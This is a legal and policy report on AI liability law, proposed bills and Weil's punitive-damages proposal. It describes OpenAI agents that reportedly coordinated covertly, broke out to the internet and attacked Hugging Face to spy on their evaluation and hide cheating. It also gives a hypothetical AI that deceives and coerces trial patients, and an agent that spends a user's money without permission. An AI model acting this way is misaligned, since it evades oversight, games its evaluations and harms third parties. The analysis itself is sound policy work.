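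## Liability law for advanced AI and the proposals to change it

Safety rules do not compensate people whom an AI system has already injured, so those people have to sue. In the United States, no federal statute yet settles who pays when an AI agent causes harm, according to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Dickinson Wright. Victims have to rely on ordinary tort law and on statutes written with human wrongdoers in mind.

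### What an American victim must prove

A company cannot escape liability by blaming its software. The Restatement (Third) of Agency treats a computer program as the instrument of whoever uses it. In 2024 a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was in effect a separate entity responsible for its own bad answer. A victim still has to work out whether to sue the developer of the model, the vendor that built a product on it or the business that ran the product.

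Weil points out that a plaintiff who sues for negligence has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that declining to build or release the system does not count. An engineer can often name the guard that a machine lacked, but even the developer of a frontier model may not know what change in training would have prevented the behaviour. The developer also holds the records that might show it.

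In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior argues that courts need not always examine the inner workings of an AI system to find fault. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. This works when everybody knows what the system should have done. The approach would help less if a model gave subtly wrong advice about a chemical process that few people understand.

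A victim can also sue under product liability law, but she must show that the AI system is a product and was defective. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that chatbots were responsible for her son's suicide, and the makers argued that a chatbot is a service. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* explains that the Florida federal court rejected this argument and let the claim proceed. The court relied on features that the mother called defective, such as the lack of an age check, and not on the ideas the chatbot expressed. The court did not decide whether the chatbot was defective. The ruling is also a weaker precedent for a victim whose only complaint is that a model gave somebody dangerous information.

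Other claimants have brought similar claims. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman alleges that a chatbot altered photographs to show her in sexually explicit images. She sued only the chatbot's maker, not the users who requested the images, and claimed negligence and strict liability for defects, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026).

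Courts could instead treat the development of frontier AI as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable. Weil thinks existing doctrine leaves room for this. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to do it if they see AI as socially useful. His prediction fits the older Restatement test, which weighs an activity's dangers against its value to the community. The newer test requires the activity to be uncommon. Businesses already use AI widely, although very few train frontier models.

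When an AI agent breaks into a computer, the computer's owner may also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The owner needs only $5,000 of loss but must show that the defendant intentionally gained access without permission, and a developer may not have known what its agent was doing. The owner could sue for negligence instead, but American courts often reject negligence and product claims for purely financial loss, without physical injury or damage to property. Much of the harm that AI agents do may be purely financial.

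### What changes in the European Union

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive covers products that go on the market after that date and expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume the defect or the causal link once the victim shows that it is likely.

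Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to property or data that they do not use solely for work. A company cannot claim if an AI agent wrecks its systems, nor can a person who has lost only money. The directive also keeps the state-of-the-art defence in most cases, which could help the maker of a model whose abilities nobody expected.

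A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people whose claims depend on fault, including some victims of discrimination or financial loss. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a company's carelessness caused the harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. These victims still depend on the fault rules of 27 national legal systems.

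### Bills that would add or remove liability

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue AI developers. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn has similar rules and would also repeal Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026).

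In October 2026, after a series of intrusions by OpenAI's agents, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act (summarised by MeriTalk, a government technology news site). Six days later, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

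The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has written two model bills, which appear in its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) and *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would protect developers instead. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reported that OpenAI supported it and Anthropic opposed it.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what | Standard | Latest known status |
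|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers who substantially modify or deliberately misuse a system | Injury, property damage, financial or reputational loss, severe distress | Negligence, broken warranty, or strict liability for a defective product | Referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee, September 2025 |
| Blackburn draft | Much the same | Much the same | Negligence, warranty and strict liability | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
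| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of AI agents | Hacking by agents | Operators: knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers: lacking reasonable safeguards despite reason to know the agent could hack | Announced October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm that their agents cause | Easier for third parties to sue than under present law | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
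| Model strict liability bill | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm | Strict liability | Model bill, July 2026 |
| Model product liability bill | Frontier developers, distributors and deployers | Harm from a defective frontier model | State product liability law, with added tests for defects | Model bill |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Frontier developers, but only if they were reckless, intended the harm or had not published safety documents | Mass casualties or $1 billion of property damage, by certain routes | Immunity for all other developers | In a state senate committee, April 2026 |

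Strict liability under the AI LEAD Act may help victims less than its name suggests. Unless a design was "manifestly unreasonable", a claimant normally has to prove it defective by showing that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative. Weil finds the same difficulty in negligence. The bill would still help claimants by defining a system's design to include unexpected skills and behaviours, so a developer could not exclude an unintended ability from the design. It would also let a court infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, and it covers financial loss. If the developer is insolvent, a deployer may have to pay instead.

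To address the problem of evidence, the Institute's product liability bill would require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. A court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. The court would also consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the system in time.

The Institute's other bill goes furthest. A frontier developer would owe damages without proof of fault or defect if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did at least $1 billion of property damage. The ordinary rules would apply below these thresholds. For five years after publishing a model's weights, a developer would also be liable for foreseeable catastrophes caused by modified copies. The Institute does not list an insurance requirement among the key provisions,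 so a developer with $2 billion in assets would still take into account only $2 billion of the losses from a $50 billion catastrophe.

Illinois SB 3444 uses similar thresholds to reach the opposite result. It would cover a catastrophe if somebody used a frontier model to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or if the model, acting without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime for a person. A developer would be immune if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report beforehand and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that met these conditions would face ordinary liability if an agent acting on its own did $900 million of property damage, but would be immune if the damage were $1.1 billion.

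OpenAI argued for consistent rules rather than a patchwork of state requirements. Developers benefit from knowing what the law requires, but a state could require the same documents without granting immunity. Developers would write these protocols themselves and could redact parts of them. The nuclear scheme also limits liability, but in return it guarantees victims up to about $16 billion. The Illinois sponsor told Politico in April 2026 that the final bill was highly unlikely to include sweeping liability relief.

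Federal change was also uncertain in late 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported in October that Congress was out of session until after the midterm elections and that President Trump had repeatedly rejected proposals for more regulation. A broader safety bill, the draft Great American AI Act, would leave existing common-law claims in place, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

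### Weil's proposal for near misses

None of these bills would make a developer pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or leaves no courts. Weil proposed a way to do this in a 2024 law review article, by combining three measures. Developers would be strictly liable for a class of AI harms. They would have to carry liability insurance that increased with a system's dangerous abilities, as forecast before training and measured before release. Courts would award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

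Courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation to the victim, to punish or deter. American courts normally require malice or recklessness. One accepted reason for punitive damages is that many victims never sue, so a wrongdoer who compensates only the ones who sue pays too little. Weil extends this reasoning to victims who could never sue because a catastrophe would have killed them or bankrupted the developer. The developer would pay for that danger in advance, after a near miss.

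In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives the example of an AI system that has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people, and some of them fall ill. The system has revealed that it will defy its supervisors' wishes, but the harm is limited enough that a court can still award damages. If training and releasing the system created a 1 in a million chance of human extinction, Weil would add punitive damages equal to a millionth of the value of avoiding extinction.

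### A $10 billion award for a $100 million accident

Suppose that each year a developer's system has a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that does $100 million of harm. It also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm, which the developer could not pay for. The expected harm is $1 million a year from the smaller accident and $100 million a year from the catastrophe. If the developer pays only for the smaller accident, it bears about 1 per cent of the total expected harm.

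To charge it for the rest, a court would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened. The developer would then expect to pay

1/100 × $10 billion = $100 million a year,

which matches the expected harm from the catastrophe.

Weil's formula for one claimant's punitive damages is

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A).

N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for, here $100 million. C_P is the claimant's own loss, and C_T is the expected harm that courts can compensate, here $1 million. If a single claimant suffered the whole $100 million loss, C_P ÷ C_T is 100, and the award is 100 × $100 million, or $10 billion.

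E_P is an elasticity that measures how closely the claimant's injury is connected with the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve her expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 per cent. E_A is the average elasticity for all the compensable harm. Suppose that one group of patients lost $50 million because the system deceived them, and another lost $50 million because it miscalculated doses. If the elasticity were 1 for the first group and 0.2 for the second, the average would be 0.6. The first group would receive about $8.3 billion and the second about $1.7 billion.

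A statute would have to define C_T carefully. Weil defines it as expected harm, but he also suggests that juries could estimate it from the harm the system has actually done, since the developer would probably withdraw the system after the accident. In this example, that would make both C_T and the award $100 million. The developer would then expect to pay $1 million a year for a risk valued at $100 million. The two methods agree only when the smaller harm is almost certain to happen.

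The developer must also be able to pay. A firm with $2 billion of assets would go bankrupt and pay at most a fifth of the award, so Weil's insurance requirement is essential to the scheme. But many American states restrict insurance for punitive damages, and OpenAI had reportedly found only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks.

### The constitutional limit

In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court overturned $145 million in punitive damages for a couple whose compensation was $1 million. The court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. It added that when the compensation is substantial, an equal amount may be the most a court can award.

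The $10 billion award is 100 times the compensation. If a court allowed an award of only nine times the compensation, the developer would pay $900 million after an accident and would expect to pay $9 million a year for a danger valued at $100 million. If the court allowed only an award equal to the compensation, the expected payment would be $1 million a year.

Under Weil's formula, the ratio of punitive damages to compensation for a claimant with average elasticity is N ÷ C_T, the expected uninsurable harm divided by the expected compensable harm. A limit of nine would therefore reduce the punitive damages whenever the expected uninsurable harm is more than nine times the expected compensable harm. Weil designed these damages for technologies where the ratio may be far higher than nine.

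An earlier case, *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), is more helpful to Weil. The Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. A court that counted potential harm could compare the $10 billion award with the trillion-dollar catastrophe. However, TXO had acted in bad faith, whereas a strictly liable developer might have taken every reasonable precaution. In *State Farm*, the Court also stressed that a defendant should be punished only for conduct that harmed the claimant. A statute that announced the formula in advance would at least give developers fair notice, which is one of the Court's concerns, but nobody can be confident that the courts would uphold it.

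### Trout's objections

Trout, who would charge developers a fee before training, objects that Weil's scheme is an unprecedented use of punitive damages, may violate due process, and would require a major change across all of tort law. Weil concedes that courts could not drop the recklessness requirement for AI alone, so he considers legislation more likely. A statute could confine the change to AI, but it would still have to satisfy due process.

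Trout also thinks that injuries correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find. Weil accepts that his scheme would work badly if catastrophes came without near misses, or if developers expected no near misses. He relies on insurance for such cases, because a developer that dismissed the danger would still have to persuade an insurer before it could train or release a system. Like other insurance mandates, this would help little against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer too.

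Another objection is that courts' estimates would be ad hoc, vary widely and miss much of the available information. Weil proposes to give juries the results of tests. For each route to catastrophe, experts would estimate the chance that the system could take it and the chance that it would if it could. If those chances were 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, and the harm were $1 trillion, that route would add $100 million to N. The total for all routes would be a lower bound, since the experts might have missed some.

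A jury would judge the danger as it looked before the accident and choose a figure that a reasonable person could have reached. Weil accepts that there may be no single correct figure. In the example, if experts' estimates of the chance that the system would act on its ability ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the award could be anything from $1 billion to $100 billion. Errors in both directions might average out for a developer that could pay any award, but not for a smaller one, which would pay the low awards in full and go bankrupt under the high ones.

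Finally, Trout doubts that punitive damages would make developers more careful, because the signal would be so indirect that they might choose to spend on good lawyers instead of safety. Under Weil's formula, a developer gains from reducing the catastrophic risk, but it has to predict years in advance how a jury will judge its efforts. Trout's fee is better in this respect because the developer knows the amount before training. But the fee depends on an equally uncertain estimate of the danger, and a government would have to collect it from every developer above the threshold, including those whose systems never hurt anyone.

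### Suppressing only the small accidents

If near misses lead to enormous awards, a developer may concentrate on preventing near misses, for example by training a model not to deceive people in small matters while leaving it capable of something far worse. Weil acknowledges this problem, and his formula deals with part of it. The table shows how different precautions affect the developer in the example if juries estimate both risks correctly.

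| Effect of the precaution | Punitive damages after a smaller accident | Expected punitive damages per year |
|---|---|---|
| No precaution | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Halves only the smaller accidents | $20 billion | $100 million |
| Halves only the catastrophic risk | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Halves both | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Eliminates only the smaller accidents | No case to bring | Nothing |

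Halving only the smaller accidents saves the developer nothing in punitive damages, because the punitive damages for each remaining accident double. The last row is the exception, as Weil recognises, because a developer that prevented every smaller accident would never pay for the catastrophic risk.

The formula also loses this protection if a court limits the award. Under a limit of nine times the compensation, a developer would pay $900 million in punitive damages after each smaller accident, whether or not it had made such accidents rarer. Halving only the smaller accidents would cut its expected punitive damages from $9 million to $4.5 million a year. Halving only the catastrophic risk would save it nothing, so the limit would encourage the behaviour that worries Weil's critics.

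Weil would also give heavy weight to each injury's elasticity, meaning how much ordinary precautions against the injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Punitive damages would be largest where elasticity is high, so developers would have less reason to look for fixes that reduce only one of the two risks.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a test case for these rules. Keith (2026) reported in *Panel* how the researcher Soham Mehta described it at a Congressional Internet Caucus event. According to Mehta, OpenAI's agents used a software package manager as a message board to coordinate during a training run between May and July. They gained unauthorised access to the internet and attacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was evaluating them, because, he said, they feared that OpenAI would detect their cheating. Mehta said that Hugging Face repelled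 the attack, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents compromised parts of the platform's systems.

Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers also tied OpenAI's agents to a May attack on RubyGems, a software package registry that temporarily had to stop accepting new users. OpenAI was still investigating in November. Agents also targeted an Australian government website with health information and scanned the United Nations' website more than 16,500 times. OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations.

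Hugging Face is the most obvious claimant. Its losses would include the costs of investigating the attack, repairing its systems and warning its users. The table shows how its claim would probably fare under each rule, assuming the damage was far below $1 billion.

| Rule | Could Hugging Face recover its losses? |
|---|---|
| Negligence today | Possibly, if it proves poor isolation or monitoring and the court allows a claim for financial loss |
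| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act today | Only if it shows that OpenAI itself acted intentionally |
| Revised EU directive | No, because only individuals can claim |
| AI LEAD Act | Doubtful, because it gives the right to sue to officials and individuals, not companies |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Probably for a later attack, if OpenAI had reason to know the agents could hack and lacked reasonable safeguards |
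| Model strict liability bill | No, because the damage is below the threshold |
| Model product liability bill | Possibly, if a court found the model defective |
| Illinois SB 3444 | As under existing law, because the immunity covers only larger harms |
| Weil's proposal | Yes, without proof of negligence |

OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to a research model that it used only internally, which makes product defect claims harder still. The AI LEAD Act would apply strict liability to a product that was defective when the developer sold or distributed it, and OpenAI had not sold or distributed this model. The bill could otherwise cover the July attack, because it would apply to any suit filed after enactment, regardless of when the harm occurred, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

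In a negligence case, the main questions would be the panel's questions about whether OpenAI had isolated the training environment properly, monitored its agents and reacted quickly enough. Hugging Face could name precautions that OpenAI should have taken, such as tighter network controls, without explaining why the model behaved as it did. This makes its case easier than most claims over a frontier model's behaviour.

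Hugging Face's users could sue if the agents had exposed their data, but each would have to prove a loss. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer fraud and unfair competition laws. Those laws normally require private claimants to have lost something themselves, so a court may ask what the group lost because of the attacks.

State attorneys general can often sue to protect the public without showing a loss of their own. More than a dozen have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and has asked the court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. If the court agreed, it would be imposing a safety rule in advance, not just ordering compensation.

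The attack would probably count as a near miss under Weil's test. Better isolation and monitoring would have protected Hugging Face and would also make it harder for a more dangerous system to escape its developer's control, so the elasticity should be high. Experts would find it much harder to agree on N. One could treat the attack as evidence that OpenAI was running a real risk of catastrophe, while another could reply that the agents attacked only to cheat on a test and that nothing suggests they would have done worse.

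Suppose the attack cost Hugging Face $5 million, there was an even chance of such an attack that year, and the same system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected compensable harm is $2.5 million, so Weil's formula gives $200 million in punitive damages, or 40 times the compensation. This multiple is lower than in the earlier example because near misses are more frequent. If OpenAI also expected to pay dozens of other victims, the multiple would be lower still and might fall within the constitutional limit.

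Under present law, Hugging Face would have to show recklessness or malice to receive any punitive damages. It might try to show that OpenAI had noticed its agents' behaviour in May and let the run continue. An organisation that the agents attacked after July would have an easier case, because by then OpenAI knew what they could do. Either claimant might settle privately, and then no jury would estimate the catastrophic risk. If courts could award the damages Weil proposes, the claimant could demand a settlement that reflected them, but OpenAI would offer much less if its lawyers expected a court to cut the award to nine times the loss.

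## Whether payment for harm can replace advance safety rules for AI

Hugging Face might recover its losses in court, but no court could act until the attack had happened. A government can also make rules that apply before anyone is hurt, such as requiring developers to test each model or to get a licence before training it. Legal scholars disagree about whether such rules or lawsuits should be the main way to govern frontier AI.

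### Four tests for choosing between them

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compared liability with regulation on four points: whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that governments had mostly chosen sensibly in leaving typical accidents to the courts and directly regulating many serious hazards to health and the environment.

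Frontier developers know more than officials do about how their models behave and what another safeguard would cost. This favours liability, which lets each developer choose its own precautions. But developers can still know very little. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) warns that the companies most eager to release models may be those that wrongly think their models are safe.

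Suppose five developers have similar models. Each model would bring society $80 million of benefit a year, all of it earned by the developer. Each also has a 1 in 500 chance per year of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm from each model is therefore $100 million a year, which exceeds the benefit, so nobody should release one. The developers' own estimates of the expected harm are $25 million, $50 million, $100 million, $200 million and $400 million. The middle estimate is correct, but the two most optimistic developers will release their models even if they would have to pay for all the harm.

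The test of ability to pay favours regulation for the largest harms. The hypothetical firm with $2 billion could not pay for a $50 billion accident, and no developer could pay for another COVID-19. A regulator can refuse a firm a licence even if the firm could not pay for the harm it might cause.

Developers can also escape lawsuits over some harms. If a thief uses AI to steal a woman's bank login, she may never learn that AI was involved. Other losses are too small to sue over. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on a grocery order without his permission. A million such purchases would cost customers over $31 million, but few would hire a lawyer. Courts also do not normally compensate anyone for interference in an election.

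Shavell lists the costs of liability as lawyers, the litigants' time and the courts, and these arise mostly after an accident, while a regulator needs a budget every year. If regulating a developer costs $10 million a year and the chance of a $50 billion accident is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected annual harm is $5 million, so regulation costs more than it could save. If the chance is 1 in 100, regulation pays for itself if it prevents 2 per cent of the expected harm.

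| Test | Everyday harm from AI | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | The developer, which favours liability | The developer, though it may know little |
| Can the developer pay? | Usually, which favours liability | No, which favours regulation |
| Can it escape a lawsuit? | Often, if losses are small or hard to trace, which favours regulation | Yes, if nobody can trace the cause or no court survives, which favours regulation |
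| What does the system cost to run? | Liability is cheaper if harm is rare | Depends on the disputed odds |

The tests for choosing between liability and regulation conflict most over catastrophes, because the developer is the best judge of the danger but the least able to pay for the harm. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that neither liability nor regulation is enough alone. Regulators lack information, and firms may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay, so a combination is generally better.

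### Liability at the centre or in the gaps

Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation if they had to choose one method. They would use tort law to fill the gap until the United States has regulated frontier AI, and would give it a supporting role afterwards. Weil would make tort law the main method, with regulation supporting it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that the central problem is an external cost, since developers gain from training powerful models while other people bear much of the risk.

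Like Shavell, he thinks a tax suits pollution that nobody can trace to one source, such as carbon dioxide. The risk added by an AI developer's decision is hard to measure in advance, but victims may be able to trace the harm afterwards. This was largely true of the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not help the woman with the stolen login.

Weil next argues that nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so a regulator could not write rules that ensured safety, short of banning models above some level of ability. A regulator can make developers adopt established precautions, but a developer that expects to pay for harm also has reason to invent new ones. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that courts can sometimes adapt faster than regulators, and add that an industry may find it harder to influence courts in many states than to influence a single agency. But they doubt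 that judges and juries have the technical knowledge to decide whether a developer took reasonable care, and many of the experts who could advise them have ties to the industry. Weil would make developers strictly liable, so courts would not have to decide whether they took reasonable care.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, one of van der Merwe's co-authors, disputed Weil's claim that a court cannot treat the release of a model as negligent when no known precaution would have made it safe. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could apply the same reasoning to a dangerous model. Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer negligence, without further evidence, when a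 model does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

His criticism of relying on liability is more damaging to Weil's case, because it concerns the knowledge developers are supposed to have. A company that investigates a danger creates records that a victim could use against it, perhaps to obtain punitive damages. Strict liability would only partly solve this, because the records could still help prove causation. A developer might even publish a model's weights, although this is more dangerous than selling access on its own servers, because there may then be no logs connecting the model to a cyberattack. Under negligence, a jury could at least hold that reckless choice against the developer.

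Liability may also make a company more reckless if it already expects to owe more than it has. Suppose a developer with $2 billion expects a court to order it to pay $5 billion. It could release a risky model that has a 30 per cent chance of earning $10 billion and a 70 per cent chance of doing another $10 billion of harm. If it doesn't release the model, its shareholders lose everything. If it does, they have a 30 per cent chance of keeping $7 billion, but society loses $4 billion on average. A regulator could stop the release.

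For these reasons, Ramakrishnan calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that the country should build on tort law. He changed his mind because highly dangerous AI abilities were emerging, and he now wants independent experts or officials to have legal power to check developers' work.

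Van der Merwe and colleagues also object that lawsuits can take years or decades and that most end in settlements, which create no precedents. Weil replies that liability can deter developers as long as they expect to pay, and that a legislature could make the rules clear in advance. He again relies on compulsory insurance to deal with overconfident developers, though he would let a developer's investors provide the money for claims instead. He admits that this requirement is partly advance regulation. Once insurance is compulsory, much of the dispute is about whether an insurer or an official should decide when a model is safe enough to release.

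### Where Weil accepts other policies

Liability works badly against a race between developers. In Weil's example, Meta publishes the weights of a model called Llama 4, Chinese developers learn from it and begin to catch up, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases a model too soon, which injures someone. No court would hold Meta responsible for that injury, so Weil thinks some direct regulation of published weights may be justified. He also supports security rules and government help against foreign spies, because a developer may be unable to stop them however large its liability for a theft.

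In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) adds that liability does not solve the shortage of safety research, and suggests prizes and public subsidies to encourage more of it. Developers might also move to countries with weaker liability laws, where American victims could struggle to collect damages. If governments took over the leading laboratories, the threat of damages would have little influence on officials, who respond more to political pressure.

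Weil concedes that his punitive damages would not deter developers from risking an uninsurable catastrophe if they expected it to come without near misses. He sees no strong reason to expect a catastrophe without near misses, but it is hard to rule out for systems that nobody has built yet.

### Harm that nobody can repair

The opinion article in Common Dreams that proposed personal liability for directors makes the more basic objection that insurance, bonds and compensation funds work only if somebody can pay for the harm afterwards. That is possible after an explosion at a chemical plant, but not if the harm is catastrophic or existential. The article concludes that only advance regulation would work. It proposes requiring frontier developers to get a federal licence before selling shares to the public, with independent tests before release and a power to halt training that no computing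 contract could override.

This is a decisive objection to relying on compensation, but liability is also meant to deter harm. Damages cannot bring back a pedestrian killed by a careless driver, yet the threat of paying them can make drivers more careful. Similarly, liability gives a rich developer reason to prevent an accident that would kill a hundred people. But as the judgment-proof model predicts, a strictly liable developer that cared only about money would spend no more to prevent the end of civilisation than to prevent its own bankruptcy.

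Liability would still give developers reason to prevent ordinary accidents, and some of the same precautions would make a catastrophe less likely. Punitive damages after near misses might strengthen this effect. But neither ordinary liability nor punitive damages would give a developer reason to take a precaution that prevented only the catastrophe. A government would have to require that precaution or charge the developer for the risk before training began.

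Weil replies that a regulator would also have to estimate the danger, earlier than a jury and with less evidence. But a regulator can often use a rougher estimate, whereas a jury setting punitive damages would need an actual figure. If a catastrophe would cost $16 trillion, a $100 million safety test is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of one by more than 1 in 160,000. Delaying a model at a cost of $100 billion would have to lower the chance by more than 1 in 160. People who disagree widely about the odds may therefore agree to require the test, even if they can't agree about the delay.

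A licence works only if the tests can reveal the danger, and it does not bind developers abroad. A strict American licence might slow a domestic developer enough for a foreign rival to take the lead with a model that was no safer. The Common Dreams article suggests an international agreement, which governments could verify because a handful of factories make the most advanced chips, but it notes that Washington had not offered Beijing one.

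### Whether liability suppresses useful innovation

One argument for negligence was that a strictly liable firm may give up an activity that mostly benefits other people. Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability could also affect which questions a model will answer. Suppose answering a question about doses of a common medicine brings 10 cents of benefit, of which the developer earns 1 cent, and causes 3 cents of expected harm. A strictly liable developer would lose 2 cents on each answer, so it would train the model to refuse. Society would lose 7 cents of net benefit with each refusal. Under negligence, the developer could let the model answer if a court would consider that reasonable.

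Weil would have the government subsidise the benefits instead of excusing the harm. A general grant would not solve the problem, because the developer would still lose 2 cents each time the model answered. The government would have to subsidise particular kinds of answers, and Ramakrishnan doubts that it could do this well for a technology with so many uses. Weil's reply is stronger when a cheap safeguard would make the answers safer without making them less useful, because liability would then mostly encourage developers to add the safeguard.

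Some critics worry more about differences between states. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes an argument by Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. A small developer may find lawyers and insurance harder to afford, although it also has less to lose from a large award. Insurance matters because, as CSIS observes, many American businesses effectively cannot carry out activities without it.

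Vaccines are the best-known example of a useful product that liability probably drove from the market. In 1986 Congress created a fund that compensates people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove fault, and that replaces most lawsuits against the makers. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that vaccine research then flourished. Haykel discusses similar no-fault schemes for harm done by AI agents. Such a scheme could pay victims quickly, but it would give developers little reason to be careful unless their contributions to the fund depended on how safe their systems were.

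Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, looked for this effect among American manufacturers by comparing firms' liability costs with their research spending and new products. Higher liability costs went with more product innovation when those costs were low or moderate, but with less when they were very high. At the sample average, liability raised the ratio of research spending to sales by 15 per cent. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing methods, which fits the idea that firms were designing safer products.

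*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines the effects of a sudden increase in liability. Around 1990, the maker of a faulty jaw implant went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied its raw material. DuPont and other large suppliers then withdrew from the market for permanent implants, where their sales were tiny compared with the possible cost of lawsuits. After this change, implant patents fell by about a third relative to patents for other medical devices, but patents in polymers, the suppliers' own field, did not fall significantly. In 1998 Congress protected most suppliers of implant materials from such lawsuits.

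The study of manufacturers gives some reason to expect that moderate liability would encourage safety research on AI. But industries with risky products may do more research for reasons unrelated to liability. A frontier developer's liability might also be in the very high range, where Viscusi and Moore found less innovation.

The implant study has the stronger design because the lawsuits came as a shock to an existing market. Its closest parallel in AI is a company that earns little from a use that could lead to large claims. A company that gives away a model's weights might stop doing so, and a developer that gets little of its revenue from medical questions might block them. The study is less useful for predicting whether developers would give up frontier models that earn billions. Counting patents also does not show how many of the lost implants would have helped patients and how many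 would have injured them.

Advance rules can suppress innovation too. Weil thinks American safety rules have almost entirely stifled the development of nuclear energy since 1974, though the Common Dreams article argues that licensing made drugs, aviation and nuclear power safer without destroying those industries. Weil expects liability to suppress innovation less for the same reduction in risk, because each developer can look for the cheapest way to reduce the danger it creates.

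### How rules and lawsuits affect each other

Suppose two developers have models that look the same to a regulator. Basic testing costs $10 million a year and prevents $20 million of expected harm from either model. Full testing costs $40 million. It prevents $25 million of harm from the safer model and $120 million from the more dangerous one. Each developer knows which model it has, but expects to pay for only 40 per cent of the harm its model does.

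| Policy | Testing of safer model | Testing of more dangerous model | Total benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | None | Full | $80 million |
| Basic testing required, no liability | Basic | Basic | $20 million |
| Full testing required, no liability | Full | Full | $65 million |
| Basic testing required, with liability | Basic | Full | $90 million |
| Basic testing required, with immunity for developers that comply | Basic | Basic | $20 million |

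The best policy combines a modest safety rule with liability. The rule makes developers do basic tests that some would otherwise skip, and liability leads others to do more than the rule requires. Giving developers immunity for complying with the rule would remove their reason to do more.

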